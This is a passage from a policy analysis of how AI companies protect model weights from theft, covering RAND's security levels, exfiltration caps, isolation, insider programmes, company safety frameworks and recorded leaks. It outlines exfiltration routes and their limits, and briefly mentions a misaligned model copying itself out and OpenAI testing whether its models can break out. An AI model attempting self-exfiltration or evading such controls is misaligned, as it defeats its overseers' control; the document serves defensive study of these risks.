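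With the cap, a theft that could have finished overnight takes 11.6 days, which gives the security team more time to notice it. If they cut the connection halfway through, the thief has only half the model. This only helps if someone is watching, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, so 11.6 days is a short time in which to detect one. The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, and it barely slows the theft of a small secret such as a training technique.

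A thousand-token reply is a few kilobytes of text, so a cap of 1 megabyte per second allows roughly 200 such replies every second. That is ample for many research groups but far too little for a popular chatbot. If a company runs a hundred sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap, a total of 100 megabytes can leave every second, and a thief with access to all the sites could take a terabyte in under three hours.

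This may explain why the experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate use, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The first group seems right about models under development, which few people use, but the second has a stronger case about models sold to the public.

### Encryption while the model runs

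A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the machine can then read them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware. The company can also verify that this hardware is running only approved code. Hackers who break into the server, or a dishonest employee of the cloud provider, should then be unable to read the weights.

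RAND found overwhelming agreement that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force, describes gaps that remained two years later: Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, chipmakers design against software attacks but not physical ones, and current products can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to leak data.

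AI companies can't fix most of this alone. Hardware security features take years to develop, so a company that wants them has to influence the chipmaker before the design is final. One alternative is to let the chips run only programs that have been checked for leaks, both individually and in combination, but this complicates the company's own engineering.

### Staff, testers, buildings and suppliers

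Some people will be able to do serious damage however good the interfaces are. An insider threat programme aims to spot threats early through vetting, monitoring and ways for colleagues to report concerns. At SL4, RAND adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors. A state can also try to get its own candidate hired. RAND thought criminals had little chance of doing this, but gave a top-priority state operation a better than 80% chance.

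Besides their expense, insider-threat programmes slow hiring and intrude on employees' privacy, and researchers used to an open workplace may resent them. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff, vetting that extends to interviews with the person and their references, and a rule that nobody works alone in the most sensitive areas. They consider this the closest a private company can feasibly get to government security clearance, but leave open whether it is close enough.

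Outside red-teaming finds weaknesses that a company's own staff have missed, such as a wrongly configured server or a forgotten entry point. RAND asks for a penetration test by an accredited outside firm at SL2. At SL3 it asks for an elite team that has access to the designs and code and also acts as a malicious insider, and at SL4 the testers should have experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. The company pays the testers' fees and has to show outsiders how its defences work. A test that finds nothing gives only modest reassurance, since a state may have more skilled people and can keep trying for years.

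Physical security protects against thieves who try to reach the machines in person. SL3 calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the servers, and for guards to search often for intruders and hidden devices. The higher levels add protection against emanations, the electromagnetic and other signals that running equipment gives off, which a nearby spy may be able to interpret. Shielding costs least when it is planned before construction, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data centre standards rarely require enough of it outside classified sites.

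A company is also exposed to its suppliers' security weaknesses. RAND gave OC3 attackers a 60–80% chance of getting closer to the weights through a company's equipment and services or through the outside code it uses, and gave states a chance of more than 80%. An SL3 company keeps an inventory of its software and requires suppliers to meet its own security standards. An SL5 company makes its hardware and software itself or buys from extremely reliable sources, which may be impossible at any price. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI that companies have no alternative to some Chinese parts because China dominates the hardware supply chain.

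### Cutting the connection

The most drastic defence is to keep the weights on a network with no outside link. RAND requires this at SL5 for all copies except those that serve customers. Isolation removes the ordinary routes for remote hacking, although RAND still estimated that a top-priority state operation would have a 60–80% chance of reaching an isolated network by digital means. Staff lose online tools, and repairs take longer because engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device, even to fix a critical fault.

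The exception for customers is a major weakness, because a model sold through an API has to accept requests from the internet. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could protect such a model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary technology might take five years to develop and deploy.

RAND is more optimistic about securing data centers that only run finished models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design that splits the system into strictly separate parts, connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical methods to check that the system behaves as intended. RAND says such a facility could be built today with proven technology, and recommends it for national security and emergency response. Securing it is a smaller task than securing a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people, and the design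 doesn't cover training the next model.

### The 2026 standard for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, sets out 262 controls, or individual security requirements, for the middle level. RAND adapted them from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible. The opponents are the same as in 2024, organised criminals and insiders. RAND estimates that a company could introduce the controls step by step within six to 12 months.

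The 31 vectors probably cover most of what such attackers can do. In the 2024 scores, OC3 attackers had more than the lowest chance of success with 29 of the 38 vectors.

NIST's catalogue is a practical choice because organisations with high security needs already use it. A company that follows it can work out what SL3 adds and skip what it has already done. An outside assessor could also go through the controls and record which ones the company meets.

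RAND's time estimate is a judgement about what is feasible, and a company that gives security low priority will take longer. But if the estimate is roughly right, a frontier company that started working towards SL3 when the standard came out could reach it by August 2027. It would then be well defended against criminals and its own staff, but a determined intelligence service might still steal the weights.

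### Preparing for states

The most detailed public work on stopping states from stealing weights is a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026 as version 0.1. Their SL5 Task Force has a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data centre providers. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and the capacity to vet staff.

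In the draft's design, an isolated network connects several sites. The network contains weight enclaves, smaller zones that hold the most sensitive models and run only code that the company has tested and signed. Each enclave stays within one building, and a physical limit on outgoing data prevents the weights from leaving over the network. Anything above the limit has to travel on an encrypted drive.

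This rule could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant data centres, because machines that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates. As a speculative alternative, the draft suggests sending the updates between sites on drives once a day. Thiergart and colleagues list the question as open. If experts could show that encrypted long-distance links would withstand attacks by a state, companies might not need the drives.

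The draft has a wider scope than RAND's 2024 levels. It also covers research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, and it considers sabotage as well as theft. It treats a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, though it has no measures specifically for that yet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who applied RAND's attacker classes to research techniques, expect the conflict between security and productivity at the top levels to be sharper for techniques than for weights.

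SL4 doesn't appear to have a comparable standard. This gap is odd because SL4 is meant to stop leading states' ordinary operations, which are far more common than their top-priority ones. Some of the long-term work for SL5 should help with SL4 too.

### Using guidance as a test

RAND presented the 2024 levels as guidelines and warned against treating them as requirements or part of a compliance regime. Each level has a goal, such as stopping criminals and insiders, and a benchmark list of measures that should achieve it. A company could adopt every measure and still be vulnerable, or omit some and be secure by other means. This makes a company's promise to reach SL3, or its claim to have reached it, ambiguous, because it might refer to the goal or to the list.

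Experts largely agreed about which measures SL1 and SL2 should include, and some wanted SL3 to be slightly stricter or looser, but they disagreed fundamentally about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would protect against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Two honest assessors could therefore inspect the same company and disagree about whether it had reached SL4.

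The objection is strongest for the highest security levels. At lower levels, the lists are concrete enough to expose obvious gaps, such as untracked copies of the weights, and the 262 controls bring SL3 much closer to a standard an assessor could test. Even a loosely defined level specifies the kind of attacker it is meant to stop, so a company that promises SL3 and loses its weights to a criminal gang has clearly fallen short.

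The SL3 controls include no inspections, deadlines or penalties, so a company that ignores them breaks no obligation unless its own policy, a contract or a law requires them. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors get companies to follow security standards, to see what the AI industry could copy.

### The cost to research

The other main objection is that the top levels would slow research, which RAND largely concedes. SL4 requires sacrificing much more productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and SL5 requires putting security ahead of keeping a service running. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and workplace culture.

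A company can limit the burden of the top levels by applying them only to models that need them. In the SL5 draft, many experiments run outside the enclaves, under lighter rules. Good interfaces also spare researchers some of the restrictions. But a company can't put off the whole decision until a state would make stealing its model a top priority. Arnold argues that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve in months, and wants government-audited facilities and vetted staff for high-risk models. The Task Force's plan is a compromise in which companies build the slow parts now and accept the restrictions only once they need them.

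Thiergart and colleagues see SL5 as mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, when a model may be worth more for internal research than as a product. If the company isolated the model at that stage, it would lose fewer sales but slow down its most valuable work. Rivals that left their own models connected could catch up, so a company has good reason not to promise SL5 unless its rivals do too. It may also be unable to achieve SL5 by itself, since RAND expects the full set of measures to require help from the national security agencies.

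## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own security standards

In May 2024, the same month that RAND published its levels, companies agreed to write their own rules for matching safeguards to danger. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted, and four more joined later. Most of the original sixteen had already signed the White House commitments, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists companies from outside the United States, including France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu.

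The Seoul text covers theft in less detail than the 2023 White House commitments. It repeats the heading of the third White House commitment, on investing in safeguards for unreleased weights, but leaves out the four duties listed under it.

The main addition at Seoul was a commitment to plan, and according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, all sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. In its framework, each company sets the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and describes those safeguards. It also commits not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below the thresholds, and the 2023 commitments had no similar provision. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and it may change its approach later if it publicly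 explains why.

By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and METR had found frameworks from twelve companies. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text calls for both.

### The attackers that ASL-3 covers

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary level, with security meant to stop most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.

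Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied at the time, required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminal gangs, terrorist groups, hacktivists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use known techniques against many targets at once. The policy excluded about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's, and state programmes that single out Anthropic, for example with a new method of attack or a compromised employee. Anthropic excluded them because its tests should confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do.

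Under this list, as under RAND's SL3, a company would clearly have broken its promise if a criminal gang stole its model weights, but not necessarily if the thief was a foreign intelligence service that had targeted the company.

Anthropic put more than 100 security controls in place for ASL-3. It requires two people to approve access to the weights, allows only approved software on employees' computers, and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits "preliminary" and did not publish them, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. As a side benefit, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems.

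The policy also calls for independent testing by expert attackers and includes an estimate that 5–10% of staff would need to work on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic's non-binding 2024 plans for ASL-3 included fake model weights as bait for intruders (Anthropic, 2026).

### A late change on insiders

On 14 May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new one excludes every insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. The only employees it still covers are those least able to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders who have access.

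Anthropic explained the change by saying that its main worry about weapons was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so employees made little difference to the risk.

The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the one about numbers is weak, because a single employee could post the file online and anyone could then have a copy without safeguards. How much the exclusion matters therefore depends on how likely such a leak is, and Anthropic gave no estimate. The timing suggests that the company expected trouble meeting the earlier wording, though its published reasons concern risk, not feasibility.

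### What Anthropic gave up in 2026

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic also committed to having at least ASL-4 security, "which would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", before training or deploying a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It had not yet worked out what ASL-4 would involve.

Under the same policy, if Anthropic failed to meet ASL-3, it would use a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no stopgap worked, it would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

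Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against states is now one of the recommendations. For a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers, or one that came with a doubling in the pace of AI progress, the policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It also recommends controls that would restrict even a company's chief executive. The recommendations are stricter than the old policy in some respects, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" them unilaterally.

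Anthropic itself promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers. It will also log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. These are promises about effort, and Anthropic could keep them even if a state could still steal its weights. It publishes more detailed targets in a separate roadmap, which it describes as public goals and "not hard commitments".

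Anthropic's firmest remaining security promise is to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections. The policy links to the 2025 announcement but no longer lists the attackers. Anthropic may change particular measures as long as the protection stays at least as robust. For models that can help a novice make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic asks less of other companies than it promises to do itself. It recommends that they take precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to its old description of ASL-2.

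Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking ability. In version 2.2, the company promised only to keep studying it, and the table of thresholds in version 3.4 leaves it out. A model like Claude Mythos Preview may need ASL-3 security because of its biology capabilities, but its hacking ability does not trigger any extra protection for its weights.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly in its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.0, the version in METR's December 2025 comparison, recommends a security level for each of several AI abilities.

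| Ability | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Helping actors with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 |
| Giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2 |
| Harmful manipulation | SL2 |
| Accelerating machine-learning research | SL3 |
| Automating machine-learning research | SL4, for the whole field |

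The levels are more specific than anything in the Seoul text, because an expert can look up what SL2 should stop. But they are only recommendations. DeepMind describes them as goals or principles in line with RAND's framework, and the concrete measures are likely to change. DeepMind's rules on release are firmer, since a model that has reached a misuse threshold goes to outside users only after an internal body has judged its safety case adequate.

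DeepMind and Anthropic also disagree about how much security the same danger requires. For a model that could help novices make biological weapons, DeepMind recommends SL2, which should stop a lone professional hacker but doesn't cover criminal syndicates or insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers organised crime and some insiders. Google may well protect its models better than its framework recommends, but it hasn't promised to in the framework.

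DeepMind adds that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It doesn't commit to reaching SL4 alone.

### OpenAI and the level it had not defined

In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, OpenAI promised security tailored "to prevent model exfiltration" for models in its two highest risk grades. The framework, revised in April 2025, now has two thresholds: High, for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical, for abilities that could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

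For High models, OpenAI "will require" security practices in six areas, including access management, supply-chain security and auditing. This wording is firmer than DeepMind's "recommended", but OpenAI's goal is vaguer. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* asks OpenAI to state which attackers it plans to withstand, as Anthropic had done, and to accept outside audits and report security incidents. Unless OpenAI names those attackers, it is hard to tell whether a theft would mean that it had broken its promise.

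A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework doesn't specify what security measures these safeguards must include. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting it in August 2026, when its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was already at or near the threshold.

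A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met either criterion. It said it was introducing "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

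A significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The paper estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and Astra came out two days later.

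The rating slowed OpenAI down, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the July break-in at Hugging Face. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

Most of the measures OpenAI described were meant to keep the model from getting out or being misused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two dangers that safeguards have to cover, misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. Theft is not one of them, although a thief could run Astra without any of the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control both. Isolation should make theft harder too. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, released at the launch, also mentions encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during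 training. But OpenAI did not say in any of these announcements which class of thief the protections should stop.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it now trained frontier models with no live internet access and had its strongest models try to break out. It also said it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting the company's safety standards would take more time.

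### Meta, xAI and the exceptions in their wording

Meta grades models as moderate, high or critical risk. For critical-risk models, it limits access to a small number of experts and adds protection against hacking and exfiltration "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Its security commitment for high-risk models has no such qualifier. Meta could therefore cite cost as a reason for weaker security on the models whose theft would do the most damage. It makes a stronger promise to stop development if it can't mitigate a critical risk.

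xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, writes that it already has security sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". An inspector could test this claim today, without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. xAI also says it guards against large-scale distillation, which Anthropic removed from its ASL-2 security standard in 2024. The claim about theft doesn't extend to states. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, goes further on paper, since its highest security level should resist thieves with state support.

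| Company | Firm wording on weights | Only recommended, or left open | Role of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3 | SL4 against states | Some duties to delay depend on how advanced or careful rivals are |
| Google DeepMind | No firm security level | SL2 to SL4, depending on ability | SL4 is for the whole field |
| OpenAI | Six groups of practices at High, safeguards in development at Critical | Which attackers to stop | It may relax its requirements if a rival acts less carefully |
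| Meta | Restricted access at the high and critical grades | What is "commercially practicable" at the critical grade | None in its security terms |
| xAI | Protection against non-state thieves | Protection against states | None in its security terms |

### Why promises depend on rivals

A state that wants an advanced model can steal it from whichever company has the weakest security. If three companies have equally capable models and only one implements SL4, the state can steal from one of the other two. The company with SL4 has protected its own secrets and slowed its research, but the world is hardly any safer.

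Anthropic made a broader version of this argument about its whole policy. It said that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous in practice than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but it had only weak evidence to persuade governments and other companies to do the same.

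Its other reason was that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards, and it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". This supports refusing to promise SL5, but does much less to justify dropping a promise to stop state-level theft, since Anthropic itself recommends roughly SL4 for that.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety commitments from any AI laboratory worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

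In Anthropic's defence, a footnote in version 2.2 already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. But the exception covered only that situation, and a reader of the main text would have expected Anthropic to meet the standard or stop. The 2026 rewrite removed the general duty. The critics are right that a promise which a company withdraws when it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little to rely on, even if Anthropic was open about withdrawing it.

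Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will match their standard, delaying if necessary.

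Neither duty applies if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, or too secretive to judge. This is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a company feels the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but doesn't promise to.

OpenAI added its own condition in April 2025, saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this could extend to releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The condition is easier to defend for releases than for weight security, because a similar model from OpenAI may add little danger once a rival's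 is available, but the theft of OpenAI's unreleased models would be no less dangerous.

### Who can change or waive the standards

Each of these standards applies only once the company decides that a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds for hacking and finds that many depend on words such as "significant" or "meaningful", which leave developers to judge how much help to an attacker is too much. A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic reworded its test for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI progress overall is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

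At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that rivals are already creating, both the board and the trust have to approve the risk report, which constrains the executives but not the company as a whole.

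Outsiders have little chance to object before a policy change takes effect. Anthropic used to promise to publish each new version of its policy beforehand, but it may now publish it the day it takes effect. Legal duties may be harder to drop. Anthropic and OpenAI address them in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so weakening a voluntary promise doesn't release either company from the law.

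Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not how well those procedures worked, so Anthropic could pass even if its weights were poorly protected.

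## How secure the leading companies are in practice

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminals and insiders but not determined states. This is the most direct evidence so far of how well either company protects its model weights.

### The December assessments

The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah, which carried a Reuters summary, notes that Reuters could not verify the rating. News outlets that retold the story did not say who carried out the assessments, when they did so, or whether they judged the companies against SL3's goal or its list of measures.

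A company that could not keep out a criminal gang would have a much more serious problem than one that only lacked some of RAND's 262 controls for SL3. RAND published the controls only in August 2026 and thought a company would need six to 12 months to introduce them, so a company that still lacked some in December could be on schedule. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, takes the rating to mean that both companies can deter criminals and other non-state attackers, which suggests that they only lack some of the controls.

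Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has studied how both companies protect their models, said on the record that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She added that SL3 is itself well below what it takes to resist a state like China. It isn't clear whether she reached these views independently or from the same assessments. She thinks resisting such a state would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. She also thinks the companies need specialist help and classified threat assessments from the US government.

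Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency and was later deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that news outlets carried. Anthropic said that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, but that stopping advanced states would take more investment and require government and industry to work together. According to ynet, its spokesperson also pointed to recent steps, including delaying a training run and setting stricter limits on the computers it uses for development. OpenAI told the newspaper, according to ProtoThema, that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, but outsiders can't test either claim.

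The ratings cover only these two companies. No comparable assessment of Google, Meta or xAI appears to be public.

### What Anthropic concedes about its own defences

The main weakness in Anthropic's weight security is that its ASL-3 protections don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that string together software flaws nobody else has found. Anthropic admitted this in an appendix to its second Risk Report, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop those attackers.

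The admission is good evidence about Anthropic, because companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and its own failings look more normal if rivals share them. The December rating of OpenAI is at least consistent with the claim.

ASL-3's exclusion of insiders may also help explain why assessors would put Anthropic just below SL3. SL3 covers employees with access to the weights, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

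The appendix lists ten security controls. Besides the two-person approvals and limits on outgoing data that Anthropic announced in 2025, they include hardware keys for logging in, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, and the public version doesn't reveal which six. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weak points from attackers, but the redactions mean that readers can't fully trust any of the controls.

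Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. It also expects AI to increase attackers' sophistication faster than defences improve. As it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model.

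Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by early April its exposure was growing faster than its defences, so it gave security priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

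Anthropic used the time to reduce the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It is a little surprising that Anthropic still had to do this almost a year after activating ASL-3.

Anthropic said it made the effort partly because Claude Mythos, its strongest line of models, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. ASL-3 left out the best-resourced attackers on the ground that a model would add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning fits badly with Anthropic's concern about Mythos, because a state that wants the model presumably expects it to add to what the state can already do.

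Anthropic's plans for defending against state attackers are at an early stage. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes of isolated systems to measure how much they would slow its work, but had not developed matching physical security. It planned to start running some finished models in isolated environments soon.

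It had also built a prototype that checks whether a reply came from a particular set of weights. This could help catch a thief who tries to smuggle data out disguised as ordinary replies, whereas a limit on outgoing data can only slow the thief down.

### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

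*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic delayed the model mainly to improve protection for weights and to work on the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. The company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, which Claude helps to write. More than 100 additional employees are moving to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

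Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and said that AI-driven searches were finding problems on a similar scale across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many issues were serious or how many remain. It does show that Anthropic was looking for flaws, and that a thief with a similar model would have had many to find.

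Postponing the training run keeps Anthropic from creating a more valuable target before the restricted clusters are ready to hold it, but doesn't protect the weights it already has. Six weeks is short compared with the six to 12 months that RAND allows for SL3 alone, so the delay makes most sense as time to finish work already under way. Anthropic will probably start training in January without being able to stop a determined state from stealing the new model's weights.

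Still, the delay was a real sacrifice for the company. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is also a modest exception to Anthropic's February argument that a company that pauses alone lets less careful ones set the pace. But Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress by January. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

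### Known leaks, thefts and intrusions

| Incident | What got out | Did weights get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2023 | LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared with approved researchers | Yes |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Details of AI designs from an internal staff forum | No, as far as anyone has reported |
| Google, 2022–23 (Linwei Ding) | More than 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centre software | No |
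| Mistral, January 2024 | A compressed copy of an older model | Yes |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks | No |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Possibly conversations in an executive conference room | OpenAI saw no sign of it |
| Anthropic, October 2026 (Cathedral) | Salary records, internal messages and some customers' details | No, according to Anthropic |

The two leaks of weights almost certainly began with someone the company had trusted with a copy. Meta let researchers apply for LLaMA in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the files on the forum 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed its 2024 leak on an employee of an early customer. These cases show how quickly a file spreads once one holder shares it, but they are little help in judging how hard it is to steal a closed model, because neither company had kept the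 leaked model entirely on its own servers.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account over almost a year while secretly working with technology companies in China. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The files described how Google builds and runs the systems that train its models, and the case did not concern model weights. A limit on outgoing data would hardly have slowed the theft, because the files were so small.

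The OpenAI case is still open. On 9 October 2026, police arrested an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives use. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, this is an insider threat that controls on the weights don't address, since executives discuss plans and methods as well as models.

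Both intrusions at Anthropic involved other companies' products. In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to rud.is. The contractors could send requests to Mythos Preview but could not copy it.

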